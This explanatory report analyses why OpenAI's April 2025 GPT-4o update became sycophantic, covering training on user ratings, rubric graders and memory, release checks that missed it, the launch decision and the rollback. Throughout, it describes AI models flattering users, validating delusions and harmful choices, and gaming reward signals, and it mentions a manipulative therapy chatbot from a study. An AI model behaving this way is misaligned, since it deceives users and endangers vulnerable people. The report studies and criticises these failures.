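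Fine-tuning might also have contributed more directly to the flattery in the April update. If OpenAI's "fresher data" included ideal answers from an existing model that already flattered users, the new model could have learned to flatter from them before any thumbs-up or thumbs-down feedback was used. This is speculation, because OpenAI did not say what the fresher data was or at which stage it used it.

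Automated grading is another possible source of the flattery. Many developers have a language model score answers against a written list of criteria, called a rubric. Bhattacharjee and colleagues chose 20 admirable values, such as empathy and supportiveness, that seemed likely to make a grading model favour sycophancy. They asked Claude Opus to write a rubric for each without mentioning sycophancy. The rubric for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

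They then trained a small Llama model on rubrics that emphasised each value and, separately, on rubrics that emphasised its opposite. After 1,000 steps, the models trained to show the values agreed inappropriately 39.88 percent of the time, compared with 36.93 percent for those trained to show the opposites. This 2.95-point gap had grown throughout training. The effect is modest, and the team had picked values that were likely to produce it. When they chose 20 values at random, the effects went in both directions.

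If OpenAI's primary signal came partly from graders like these, it may have rewarded some forms of agreement while discouraging others. OpenAI has not said whether it did. The experiment shows that replacing users' clicks with an automated judge wouldn't guarantee candour, because a kindly worded rubric can reward the same behaviour.

### What memory adds

Bhattacharjee and colleagues measured their largest effect on a model's behaviour without any training. They wrote 3,298 messages designed to draw a model into agreeing when it shouldn't, each in the voice of an invented person. They gave the messages to 14 models, including GPT-4o, with and without a one-paragraph profile of that person. Adding the profile raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by 6.97 percentage points on average.

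The rate rose in all 14 models, by between 0.3 points (Claude 4.6 Opus) and 21.4 points (GPT-4o Mini). A profile of somebody else barely changed it, and a long conversation about maths, science and coding lowered it slightly, so the extra agreement seems to come from information about the user and not just from longer input. The effect weakened when the profile was further from the message. With about 32,000 tokens (words or parts of words) of conversation between them, the rate was 2.4 to 3.5 points above normal, depending on the topic of that conversation.

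This makes OpenAI's remark on memory look too cautious in hindsight. Seventeen months after OpenAI wrote that it had no evidence of a broad effect, there was evidence of one across 14 models from several companies. But the evidence came from invented people and deliberately awkward messages, so it can't show how often memory affects real ChatGPT users, whose saved memories may be sparse or irrelevant.

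The result also complicates OpenAI's explanation of the April update. A profile changes a model's replies during a conversation without altering any reward or retraining the model. OpenAI said in its release notes that the update had improved the timing of saved memories, so the model may have had more useful personal details available when it replied. In that case, memory could have made the flattery worse without weakening the primary reward signal, and OpenAI's account would have treated two different mechanisms as one.

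Memory was probably not the main problem, though. Without any profile, the 14 models' rates of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.18 percent to 47.88 percent. These differences are much larger than the effect of a profile, and they presumably come mostly from how the companies built and trained their models.

### A new cause, or more of an old one

OpenAI described training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as routine in its first post, but as something the update had added in its second. Both could be true if it had previously used the ratings in some other way, but it didn't explain. Georgetown Law quotes a Reddit comment from someone working on model behaviour at OpenAI, who said the company "didn't bake in enough nuance" when it incorporated user feedback. That suggests a problem with how OpenAI used the feedback, but doesn't indicate how long it had been doing so.

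In December 2025, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had relied on users' preferences for much longer than its explanations suggested. The article, *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025), said that an internal shift towards user feedback had helped make GPT-4o sycophantic. According to the fuller Journal text reproduced in *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off* (Low, 2025), ChatGPT showed people two replies side by side, millions of times a day, and OpenAI trained GPT-4o on a distillation of their choices. Staff called this "local user preference optimization", or LUPO.

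People who worked on the model said the method had shaped GPT-4o since before its release in May 2024. Early versions trained heavily on user signals did little better than others on OpenAI's internal tests of science and reasoning. But when the company entered one anonymously in LM Arena, people loved it. Engineers kept using the signals in later updates, even though some staff had warned that overusing them could make the model unsafe. One person told the Journal that you could put these preferences into the training algorithm and "max out the score".

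LM Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, is where Bhattacharjee and colleagues found the 23.4-point preference for agreeable answers to invalid moral claims. OpenAI was therefore taking encouragement from a contest whose voters, at least on some questions, rewarded the behaviour it later had to withdraw. This doesn't show that flattery won GPT-4o its votes, since people may have liked its speed, clarity or jokes.

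The Journal relied on unnamed people and didn't report how much weight the comparisons carried in any particular update. OpenAI replied that it balances user feedback with expert review, safety systems and extensive testing. It also said it had adjusted its training so that user-feedback signals would not become too powerful in future models, which is at least consistent with the signals having been too powerful before.

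The likeliest reading of the evidence seems to be that the new thumbs signal and a long reliance on users' choices together caused the flattery. The thumbs signal can't explain why GPT-4o had been growing more flattering before the April update, and the reliance on users' choices can't by itself explain why the flattery became so much worse in a matter of days. If side-by-side choices in the invented short story example had already carried a weight of 0.25 and favoured flattery as strongly as the thumbs did, the candid reply's lead would have shrunk from 0.30 to 0.10 before anyone added a thumbs reward. Adding that reward with a weight of 0.15 would then have put flattery ahead by 0.02, even without memory or fresher data.

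In that case, the thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback was a cause of the April flattery, but only the last and most visible part of a larger cause. Removing it would restore a lead of 0.10, not 0.30, and any later change that cut the lead by a little more than 0.10 would make the model flatter users again, even if that change had nothing to do with the feedback.

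## Why the release checks missed it

The flattering April model reached users only because it had passed OpenAI's own checks. In its post of 2 May, OpenAI described four kinds of check: offline evaluations, hands-on testing by staff, safety evaluations and small A/B tests. These ranged from maths problems to the risk of bioweapons, but none tracked sycophancy, even though models were supposed to avoid it under OpenAI's Model Spec.

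### The four checks

An offline evaluation is a fixed set of prompts with a method for scoring the answers. OpenAI's sets covered maths, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness. The company treated the scores as a rough guide to how useful people would find a model, and could drop a low-scoring candidate early. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), reports that engineers built many versions of GPT-4o for the April update and kept the handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety.

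OpenAI conceded that its offline evaluations "weren't broad or deep enough to catch sycophantic behavior". These evaluations were probably the best place to catch flattery, because whoever writes the test decides what a good answer is, whether or not it pleases the user. A tester could have written fifty hopeless business plans and counted how many the model praised. OpenAI tested personality but hasn't said how, and if warmth raised the score, a flattering model may have done well.

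OpenAI described its safety evaluations as the ones that block a launch. Most of them tested whether the model would help a malicious user do harm. Flattery doesn't fit that pattern. The user who wrote about radio signals coming through the walls asked for nothing forbidden, so the model had nothing to refuse. OpenAI also tested high-stakes questions on subjects such as suicide and health, which are closer to that user's case. But someone who says they have stopped taking their medication hasn't asked a question, and a model that can answer questions about the drug correctly could still congratulate them. OpenAI had evaluations for hallucination and deception too, but used them more to track progress than to block launches, so a sycophancy test used the same way might not have stopped the release.

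OpenAI also tested models that might be at the frontier of capability for severe dangers such as cyberattacks, and had people deliberately try to make them misbehave, which is called "red teaming". It didn't say whether the April update went through either check. GPT-4o had gone through both in 2024, and OpenAI's safety report on the model, the *GPT-4o System Card*, includes a test of whether it could shift people's political opinions. Georgetown Law points out that OpenAI removed "mass manipulation" from the risks it checks before release only ten days before the April update. The timing looks bad, but keeping that category probably wouldn't have helped, because persuasion tests measure how much a model can change people's opinions, and a sycophantic model leaves those opinions unchanged.

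Hands-on testing was the only check that didn't require someone to have anticipated the fault. Experienced model designers who knew the Model Spec well spent a long time talking with each candidate, and OpenAI relied on them to notice what the automated tests and A/B tests might miss. They were well placed to notice flattery, since it shows up in ordinary conversation. But they reported impressions, and apparently didn't measure how often the model flattered users or whether it did so more than the previous version. Their doubts also could not formally block a launch.

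Once a model had passed its safety checks and looked like an improvement, OpenAI ran A/B tests. It gave the new version to a small number of users and looked at their thumbs ratings, their choices between answers shown side by side, and their usage. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that one candidate, known inside the company as HH, stood out because users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it daily. OpenAI did not say whether a poor result could block a launch by itself, though it's hard to imagine the company releasing a model its users disliked. The tests were a seriously flawed check for flattery because a model could do better on them by flattering users more.

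### A test with the same bias as the training

OpenAI relied partly on users' thumbs ratings both to train the model and to evaluate it in an A/B test. If those ratings favour flattery, any flattery the training added would count as an improvement in the test. This is an inference from OpenAI's account of its training and tests, and the company did not draw it itself.

The invented short story example shows how large the effect could be. Users scored the candid reply 0.4 and the flattering one 0.9, while the primary signal scored them 0.8 and 0.5. With all three changes made, the averages would shift like this:

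| | Before the changes | After the changes |
|---|---|---|
| Flattering replies | 5% | 65% |
| Average user score | 0.425 | 0.725 |
| Average primary score | 0.785 | 0.605 |

Anyone who looked only at the users' scores would see a clear success. A bigger trial wouldn't correct this, because adding users reduces random error but not a bias that all the users share.

The A/B test also had users judge answers to their own messages. *Sycophancy and the art of the model* (Lambert, 2025) quotes John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who had since left, as saying that this arrangement is probably a source of sycophancy in training data. The same risk applies when the arrangement is used in a test.

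Choosing among several candidates also favors flattery. Suppose OpenAI had never trained on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and had built five versions that happened to differ in how much they flattered. Picking the version users liked best would still tend to select one of the more flattering ones. If the candidates' scores follow bell curves, the winner of five is on average about 1.16 × r standard deviations more flattering than a typical candidate, where r is the correlation between flattery and approval. With r at 0.5, the winner would average 0.58 standard deviations above typical, which is more flattering than roughly 72 percent of the versions the engineers might have built.

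Choosing the version users like best is reasonable, because it also favours versions that are clearer, faster or more accurate, if users like those qualities. It becomes risky when no other step removes the flattering versions. OpenAI had narrowed the candidates by intelligence and safety, and neither criterion would have removed the flattering ones.

The A/B results would not have revealed the harm to the people most at risk. In the 2024 experiment on training with simulated thumbs ratings, the vulnerable users were the ones who rewarded the harmful answers. If ChatGPT told a real person in the same position to be proud of stopping their medication, they might well press thumbs-up and come back the next day, and OpenAI would have counted both as success.

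Users liked HH in the trial, but many people complained about it within a weekend. Hill and Valentino-DeVries say that the complaints came from OpenAI's "most vocal users", who may not have been typical. People in a trial also rate their own conversations without seeing anyone else's, whereas on X they could see ChatGPT telling many other users that they were geniuses. It is quite possible that most users did prefer HH. If so, the A/B test measured popularity correctly, and OpenAI was wrong to treat popularity as evidence that the model was good for people.

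OpenAI conceded the two halves of this argument in different parts of its post. It said that user feedback in training can favour agreeable answers, and that its A/B tests "didn't have the right signals" to show sycophancy in enough detail. It never connected the two points, which affects the remedy. Adding a missing signal to the dashboard would not be enough if users' approval is itself biased. OpenAI would also need a judge other than the person being flattered, or a measure of how things later turned out for that person. In its first explanation, OpenAI had promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction in the feedback it collects, which is a step in that direction. Return rates are a poor substitute, because people come back both to things that help them and to things they depend on.

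### Was the gap foreseeable?

Staff at OpenAI were worrying about emotionally vulnerable users five years before the update. In 2020 the company let outside developers build on its language model, and one of the resulting products was Replika, an app for creating chatbot friends. Some users said they needed their Replika to manage depression and suicidal thoughts. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, this alarmed Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI at the time. Krueger tested the model with questions about eating disorders and suicide and found that it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. Staff debated whether to keep supplying Replika, and some argued that adults should be free to do as they liked. The two companies eventually stopped working together.

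Krueger later told the Times that training chatbots to keep people coming back carried risks, and that some of the harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". Krueger was speaking in hindsight, but the tests and internal argument from the time show that OpenAI knew people in distress would confide in a chatbot. They don't show that anyone expected a new reward signal to make GPT-4o flatter its users.

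In 2022 Ethan Perez and colleagues at Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, developed an evaluation for sycophancy. As Sharma and colleagues describe it, the user in each prompt introduces themselves as holding a view on a subject such as politics or philosophy, and the model answers a multiple-choice question about it. A sycophantic model picks the answer the user would like. Anthropic's test sets are free to download, and *OpenAI base models are not sycophantic at any size*, a post on the Alignment Forum, reports an outsider's quick analysis using one of them on OpenAI's models. The results differed a good deal from Anthropic's, which suggests that OpenAI had reason to test its own models rather than rely on Anthropic's findings.

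A 2023 study by Sharma and colleagues came much closer than multiple-choice tests to measuring whether a model would praise a bad poem. The researchers asked five assistants, including OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, to comment on poems, arguments and maths solutions. They then asked again after adding a line such as "I wrote this" or "I really dislike this", and counted how often the comments became more positive. The assistants consistently tailored their feedback to the user. These findings, along with the code and data needed to run the test, were public eighteen months before the April update.

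OpenAI's 2024 safety report on GPT-4o also had a section on emotional reliance. Early testers had used language that suggested a bond with the model, such as "This is our last day together", and OpenAI noted that a model that remembers personal details could encourage dependence. The company said it intended to study this further.

OpenAI studied emotional use of ChatGPT with researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe et al., 2025) reported the results about three weeks before the update. In November 2024 the researchers surveyed people who used ChatGPT's voice mode and received 4,076 responses. They also recruited 2,539 people for a 28-day trial, of whom 981 finished. Participants used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day and were randomly assigned to text, a neutral voice or a more engaging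 voice, and to personal topics, practical topics or no set topic.

The people who used ChatGPT most ended the month lonelier, less sociable and more dependent on it. That doesn't establish that ChatGPT harmed them, because participants chose how much to use it and the trial had no group that went without a chatbot. The effects of voice were mixed, and the team found no significant evidence that the model's personality changed how people behaved. The trial did not test flattery. The study therefore doesn't prove that OpenAI knew the April model would hurt people.

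Still, Phang and colleagues name sycophancy and mirroring (copying a user's manner or mood) as ways a model might exploit social cues to win higher ratings, and they cite the 2024 experiment on thumbs ratings as evidence. So OpenAI's own researchers had published a warning about this kind of reward shortly before the company released a model trained partly with it. They also write that emotional effects fall on a small group of users and may disappear when a company averages over its whole platform, as an A/B test does.

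The team had even built tools that could have given a rough comparison between a new model and the old one. These were 25 automatic classifiers, prompts that have a language model look for emotional cues in a conversation. Six of them examined the chatbot's messages, including one for mirroring. OpenAI ran the set on nearly 400,000 conversations from late 2024. The classifiers were imperfect, and none of those six tested for unearned praise. OpenAI said on 2 May that its research on mirroring and emotional reliance had not yet become part of the release process.

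The same was true of two other efforts. In February 2025, ten weeks before the update, OpenAI announced that it had begun gathering prompts to test its models against "each principle in the Model Spec", and published the first of them. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that work on sycophancy tests was also under way when OpenAI released HH. OpenAI had therefore recognised that it lacked these tests and started to develop them, but it was wrong to keep releasing personality updates before they were ready.

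However, OpenAI said it had not seen people use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice as much "even a year ago". The data partly support this, since Phang and colleagues found that even among the heaviest users of voice mode, most people rarely or never triggered most of the classifiers. But a year before the post, in May 2024, GPT-4o had only just come out. The safety report, the survey and the trial all came later, as did a run of strange emails in March 2025 in which people told Altman and other leaders that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. OpenAI's remark may explain why it had no such test in 2024, but by April 2025 it had several reasons to want one.

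### What a sycophancy test could have caught

OpenAI also argued, correctly, that its evaluations "won't catch everything". Lambert thinks the company was already checking hundreds of signals before a release and finds it impressive that such failures don't happen more often. Lambert also thinks OpenAI made its training more complex faster than it expanded its tests. Memory makes testing harder, because OpenAI would have to invent users with realistic histories, and no set of them could cover everyone.

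A standard sycophancy test might also have been falsely reassuring. The tests published by Sharma's team failed to expose the manipulative models that Williams and colleagues trained. Adding safety data even improved the models' scores, while the therapy chatbot kept encouraging people's harmful urges.

Sharma's feedback test could also miss sycophancy in a case like GPT-4o's. It compares a model's comments on work the user likes with its comments on work the user dislikes, so a model that praises everything would show little difference and could pass. To catch such a model, OpenAI would have needed examples it already knew to be bad, like the fifty hopeless business plans. Steven Adler, who led OpenAI's testing for dangerous capabilities, was certain that the company should have tested for sycophancy. But Adler also asked what the tests would have shown, in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?*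 (sjadler, 2025).

Whether a small test would have caught the problem depends on how much the model had changed. Suppose OpenAI had tried twenty bad plans on the models in the short story example. The original model, which flatters 5 percent of the time, would praise about one of them, and the model with all three changes would praise about thirteen, a difference that would be easy to notice. A model with only one of the changes flatters 14 percent of the time and would praise about three, but almost half the time it would praise two or fewer, which is hard to tell from the original. A small test would catch a large, sudden change but could easily miss a gradual one spread over several updates.

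Tests also end up small when a company tries to cover everything. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes OpenAI's first full set of Model Spec tests, which has 596 prompts for 225 separate points, an average of fewer than three per point. Guo and Wolfe call the result a "low-resolution view" and leave finer measurement to other tests.

The limits of testing would therefore excuse OpenAI for missing a slight increase in flattery, or a model that flattered only a few vulnerable people, but not for having no release test for sycophancy. OpenAI's written rules already forbade it, its staff had been discussing it, and others had measured it in the company's models. The April model's sycophancy was also easy to detect, since users exposed it within days by describing absurd businesses. The limits of test sets are irrelevant to the A/B trial, where the problem was what OpenAI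 counted as success.

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, a 2026 paper by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI, describes a partial way to find faults that nobody has thought to list. The researchers took real conversations with an existing model, had a new model write the next reply, and searched the replies for bad behaviour. In hindsight, this would have revealed a new way of gaming rewards in GPT-5.1 before its release, but for GPT-5.4 the method underestimated the rate of the same fault by a factor of 21. The team tried it only on GPT-5 models, so nobody knows how it would have done on HH. In April 2025 the nearest thing OpenAI had was a group of experts who talked to the model, and some of them thought something was off.

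## Why the update was launched despite testers' doubts

In the last week of April 2025, OpenAI's update had good test scores and trial users liked it, but some expert testers had doubts. OpenAI decided that the doubts weren't enough to hold the update back.

### OpenAI's account

In its post of 2 May, OpenAI described the decision as whether to withhold the update "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". By its account, the warning was faint because the model felt only slightly off to testers and nobody explicitly raised sycophancy. OpenAI also expected the update to be "fairly subtle", which is why it did not announce it proactively. That expectation may have made a vague complaint about tone easier to dismiss.

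Although the update turned out badly, the decision to launch it was not absurd given what OpenAI says it knew at the time. The testers apparently couldn't name a fault, the other checks looked good, and OpenAI could reverse the update if it went badly.

OpenAI relied on its expert testers to catch problems that its metrics missed. Their opinion can change a launch decision only when it conflicts with the metrics, so if OpenAI follows the metrics in those cases, the testers have no influence on launches.

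OpenAI could also have postponed the launch for a few days, asked the testers for the conversations that had bothered them, and looked for a pattern. It did not mention this option when it described its decision.

### The New York Times' account

In November 2025, Hill and Valentino-DeVries gave a fuller account in The New York Times, which had interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Some spoke with the company's approval, others anonymously because they feared losing their jobs.

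Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, oversaw the update. He had joined OpenAI in 2022 from consumer technology companies and wanted figures on how people used the product. In early 2023 OpenAI hired an audience measurement company to track hourly, daily, weekly and monthly use of ChatGPT. Turley told the reporters that this was controversial, because colleagues who were used to judging their work by how impressive it was didn't see why usage mattered. By April 2025 the return rate, the share of users who came back daily or weekly, had become an important measure of success.

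HH, the version that OpenAI released, did well on that measure in the A/B tests, according to four employees. Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, then ran the hands-on check. One member said the team found that HH "felt off". Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe the model as too eager to prolong conversations and to validate users in over-the-top language. Three employees said that Model Behavior had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. But the reporters write that OpenAI gave performance metrics more weight than the team's impressions when it decided to release HH.

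Over the years, the Model Behavior group had helped turn ChatGPT from what the reporters call a prudent robot into a warm, empathetic friend. It would be hard to argue that the group simply disliked friendly chatbots, so if it thought the warmth had gone wrong, its opinion deserved some weight.

### Where the two accounts differ

| Point | OpenAI | Hill and Valentino-DeVries |
|---|---|---|
| Trial users | Seemed to like the model | Preferred its answers and were likelier to return daily (four employees) |
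| Testers | Some felt it was slightly off | Model Behavior said it felt off (one team member) |
| Sycophancy | Nobody explicitly flagged it in hands-on testing, though staff had discussed the risk "for a while" | Model Behavior created a Slack channel about it (three employees, no date) |
| Reason for launching | Positive signals from users | Metrics won out (no source given) |
| Who decided | No name | No name, but Turley oversaw the update |

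The accounts mostly agree. The claim that HH felt off comes from a single person, but it is the best supported because OpenAI had already admitted it. The claim about return rates adds to OpenAI's account without contradicting it. OpenAI had said it looks at "usage patterns", among other things, in A/B tests, but not what it found for this update.

The accounts conflict mainly on whether anyone recognised the flattery as sycophancy before the launch, and that depends on when the Slack channel began. If Model Behavior created it while testing HH, OpenAI's statement is accurate only if a discussion on Slack doesn't count as part of hands-on testing. If the channel existed before that testing, it may have concerned earlier versions of GPT-4o, which would fit with OpenAI's remark about long-running discussions and with Altman's admission, quoted by Fortune, that the last couple of updates had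 been too sycophantic. If the team created the channel after the launch, it has no bearing on the decision to launch.

The article mentions the channel after the testers' verdict and before the decision, which suggests that it predated the launch, but reporters don't always recount events in strict order. It seems most likely that some testers were already worried about sycophancy and nobody turned the worry into a formal objection. The two accounts may also have been hard to tell apart at the time, since a complaint about "over-the-top language" could be read as a comment on style or as a warning about sycophancy.

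OpenAI had a reason to say that nobody named the problem before launch, since that makes the company look less careless, and members of Model Behavior had a reason to say they did name it, since that reflects well on them. These motives don't show that anyone lied, and OpenAI did volunteer that it had overruled its testers.

OpenAI cooperated with the article to some extent, and Turley gave an interview. Hannah Wong, a spokesperson for the company, said it pays attention to whether users come back "because that shows ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to". This defends the measure in general, but the article contains no reply from OpenAI about the Slack channel or about how much the return rate counted in the decision to launch.

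Others have since claimed more than the evidence supports. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions* says that Model Behavior "warned against the release" and that management approved it to prioritise engagement, but Hill and Valentino-DeVries report neither. A team can say that a model feels off without asking anyone to stop the release, and managers can be swayed by a good A/B result because they think it means the model is better.

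### What the lawsuits add

Lawsuits against OpenAI in 2026 make much stronger accusations, but those about overruled safety staff concern the original release of GPT-4o in May 2024. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that OpenAI moved that launch forward to beat Google by a day and compressed months of testing into a week, and that Altman personally overruled staff who wanted more time. Tech Justice Law's *Winters Complaint* (2026), filed for a pastor who nearly died of blood clots after allegedly following ChatGPT's medical advice, accuses unnamed employees of overriding recommendations to delay the same release.

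If these allegations are true, OpenAI had overruled cautious staff before, which makes it easier to believe that it would do so again. But the situations were different. In 2024, safety staff allegedly asked for more time. Neither account of the April 2025 decision includes such a request from the testers or a deadline set by a competitor.

Florida also calls sycophancy a feature that OpenAI designed to draw users into deeper conversations. People's Daily's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that eight more states made a similar allegation in October. Florida's complaint cites a Washington Post analysis of 47,000 conversations, in which ChatGPT said "yes" to users about ten times as often as "no". That is evidence of how ChatGPT behaved, but it doesn't show what anyone intended. The Times' reporting supports the weaker claim that OpenAI chose the version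 people came back to, and that this version flattered them.

The state alleges that Altman has personally chosen which ChatGPT features go into production, which would imply that he approved the launch, but it cites no source for the allegation.

Sworn testimony from May 2026 raises a broader doubt about how OpenAI approved its launches. According to Harrison Dupré's *Under Threat of Perjury* (2026), former chief technology officer Mira Murati said Altman had wrongly told her that the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety board. Her testimony wasn't about the April 2025 update. The problem with that update was that reviewers who had doubts had no formal power to block it, and OpenAI has never suggested that it skipped a required review.

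Better evidence may emerge from a multistate investigation and private lawsuits. Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026) reports that in June 2026, 42 state attorneys general demanded OpenAI's records on model sycophancy, user engagement and retention, and internal policies. OpenAI said it would engage constructively with them. Several private cases have also been proceeding together in a San Francisco court since February, according to Tech Justice Law. The Slack messages would be dated, and a record of the launch meeting might show whether anyone cited the return rate as a reason to launch.

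### What needed fixing

OpenAI had no measurement of sycophancy to weigh against the favourable A/B results. The remedy is a test whose score can stop a launch, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries say the company's main takeaway was that it urgently needed such tests. A sycophancy test probably would have been enough in April, because OpenAI trusted numbers and might have acted on a bad score even though it did not act on testers' doubts. But that test would not catch a different fault that nobody had thought to measure.

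OpenAI also gave favourable metrics more weight than its experts' judgement, which Willison considered its biggest mistake. The remedy is a veto for the testers, like the one Mowshowitz proposed, rather than another test. A veto could have stopped the HH update even if no tester had used the word "sycophancy". On 2 May, OpenAI promised something similar, saying it would block launches based on qualitative signals "even when metrics like A/B testing look good".

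The third possible fault was that OpenAI valued return rates too highly. Fixing it would mean changing what the company counts as success, for example by not counting a higher return rate in an update's favour until it knew why people were coming back. Wong's defence of the measure is fair for a tool that people use to write code or plan a trip, but much weaker for a chatbot that people confide in.

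The evidence for this fault is the weakest of the three. OpenAI admitted the other two, that it lacked a sycophancy test and that it overruled its testers. But nobody has shown that HH's return rate was decisive, and users' preference for its answers might have been enough on its own. Still, this fault would be the hardest to catch with the other remedies. If a future model flattered so skilfully that the testers liked it and the sycophancy test missed it, the numbers and the testers would agree, and the higher return rate would still look like a reason to launch.

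### When testers dislike something harmless

The testers' unease about HH was justified, so OpenAI's promise to act on qualitative warnings seems obviously right, but it is harder to apply when the warning is ambiguous. For example, an update might make ChatGPT better at maths but a little brisker, and several testers might complain that it now feels cold. They may have noticed a real problem, or they may just miss the old voice. Because OpenAI combines many changes in one update, blocking the launch over their complaint would also deny users the better maths.

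Testers with an absolute veto could block a safer model, and the reaction to GPT-5 shows that this worry is realistic. GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025. Experts told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that it was safer, and it was also less validating. Some users complained that it was colder and that they felt they had lost a friend. Testers with the same tastes could have vetoed it.

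This example uses invented numbers to illustrate the tradeoffs. Suppose that out of 1,000 updates, 100 make the model seriously flattering and 900 are harmless. Testers feel uneasy about 80 percent of the flattering updates and 30 percent of the harmless ones. Trial users approve of 90 percent of the flattering updates and 70 percent of the harmless ones, regardless of what the testers think. Suppose OpenAI can also run a follow-up test that blocks 90 percent of the flattering updates and 10 percent of the harmless ones.

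| | Flattering | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| All updates | 100 | 900 |
| Testers uneasy | 80 | 270 |
| Testers uneasy but users approve | 72 | 189 |
| Of those, blocked by the follow-up test | 65 | 19 |

In this example, an update that makes testers uneasy has a 23 percent chance of being flattering (80 out of 350). If users also approve of it, the chance rises to 28 percent (72 out of 261), because users like flattery. Users' approval is therefore a reason to take the testers' doubts slightly more seriously, but OpenAI treated it as an answer to them.

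Even so, most of the doubts are false alarms. An absolute veto would block 189 harmless updates to stop 72 flattering ones. That might be worthwhile if a flattering update endangers people in crisis and a blocked one only leaves ChatGPT unchanged. But if testers object to about a third of all updates, the people who want to launch will learn to discount their objections, and a formal veto may be dropped after repeated disputes over harmless changes. OpenAI didn't say how often its testers had similar doubts about earlier updates that turned out fine, which would help in judging how careless it was to overrule them in April.

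The follow-up test does much better than an absolute veto. It stops 65 of the 72 flattering updates and blocks only 19 harmless ones, while delaying the other 170 harmless ones by a few days. OpenAI could give the prompts that troubled testers to the old and new models, then ask people outside the team to judge the answers without knowing which model wrote them. If the judges couldn't tell the models apart, or the difference was only a matter of taste, the update could go ahead. HH was so blatantly flattering that testing it with a few dozen bad business plans would probably have been enough to decide within an afternoon.

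This won't work if the testers can't reproduce what bothered them, or if the fault appears only after weeks of conversation. Someone then has to decide whether to launch with the doubt unresolved, and OpenAI's promise does not specify who decides or how many uneasy testers are enough to stop a launch. The decision should probably depend on what the update is for, since a security fix may be worth releasing despite a vague complaint about tone, while a new personality can usually wait.

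## What the rollback restored

By the Sunday after the launch, users had shown that the testers' unease was justified. OpenAI had to stop the flattery, which is called containment, and remove whatever had caused it, which is called correction. Containment can stop a problem while leaving its cause in place.

Restoring an earlier version of a model is a good way to contain a fault because it doesn't require a diagnosis. OpenAI could stop using HH, the flattering April version, without knowing why it flattered people. But a rollback leaves the training methods, release tests and launch rules as they were, so OpenAI could have built another model like HH the following month.

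A rollback undoes only what changed between two versions. It can come close to a correction, but only if the older version was sound and nobody reintroduces the change. It therefore matters a good deal whether the version OpenAI restored was sound.

### The emergency prompt

OpenAI first rewrote the system prompt, late on Sunday 27 April. It did not publish the text, but Willison (2025) found that a well-known jailbreaker (someone who tricks models into breaking their rules) had both the old and new versions, and posted the differences.

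In the old prompt, OpenAI instructed the model to adapt to the user's tone and preferences as the conversation went on, and to try to "match the user's vibe, tone, and generally how they are speaking." OpenAI removed that passage. In the new prompt, it instructed the model to "engage warmly yet honestly with the user", to be direct, to "avoid ungrounded or sycophantic flattery", and to show professionalism and "grounded honesty".

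OpenAI confirmed that the deleted line about matching the user's vibe was not to blame, according to a correction by Willison, who had first called the old prompt the cause. People had reason to blame the deleted lines, because Aidan McLaughlin, who works at OpenAI, had written that the company launched with a system message that had "unintended behavior effects" and had since "found an antidote". But other observers said the line about the user's vibe had been in the prompt for much longer. An old instruction can't by itself explain a sudden jump in flattery, though it may have made a newly flattering model worse.

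OpenAI could change the prompt quickly, but the change could have only a limited effect. In its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a safety report on the model that later replaced GPT-4o, OpenAI acknowledges that system prompts affect a model's answers less than changes in post-training do.

OpenAI explained that the rollback took about a day because the company had to keep the service stable. Switching models takes more work than editing a prompt because the company has to load the other model onto the machines that answer users while those machines keep running. Free users got the old version before paying users, which suggests OpenAI switched users in stages.

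OpenAI also adjusted the prompt of the model that stayed in service, according to the system card. It may only have left Sunday's wording in place. But it would have had less reason to tell the restored model not to flatter people if it had been fully satisfied with that model.

### Which version came back

On 29 April OpenAI said people were now using "an earlier version with more balanced behavior". On 2 May it called this the previous version of GPT-4o. OpenAI did not name or date the version in either post.

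Hill and Valentino-DeVries identify the restored version as GG, the update from late March. They report that GG was one of the versions Altman had called too sycophantic, and that OpenAI kept it because going back further would have lost its gains in maths, science and coding. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* names a different version, dated 20 November 2024. The Times' account is more convincing because its reporters interviewed dozens of people at OpenAI, and because a November version could hardly have been the "previous" one when ChatGPT had received an update in March.

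OpenAI's description and the Times' are compatible, because "more balanced" is a comparison with HH, and a model could be much more balanced than HH and still flatter people too much. But most readers of a post announcing that OpenAI had removed an "overly flattering" update would have assumed the flattery was gone too. OpenAI did say it was still testing further fixes, but it didn't say the restored version needed them.

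Part of the evidence against GG is Altman's remark about "the last couple of GPT-4o updates". Live Science's *'Annoying' version of ChatGPT pulled after chatbot wouldn't stop flattering users* (2025) dates it to 27 April, the day before OpenAI began restoring GG. If "couple" meant two, GG was one of the two updates he meant. But the post was casual, and Altman may not have been counting carefully.

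Users had also complained before HH came out. *ChatGPT's Flattery Problem* (Crouse, 2025), published on 22 April, described Reddit threads with thousands of upvotes in which people found that ChatGPT was relentlessly chipper and would not challenge even their worst ideas. Crouse blamed the 27 March update, which OpenAI had promoted as more "intuitive, creative, and collaborative". eWeek, which published the article, still wrote after the rollback that the problem "seemed to stem from the March 27 update".

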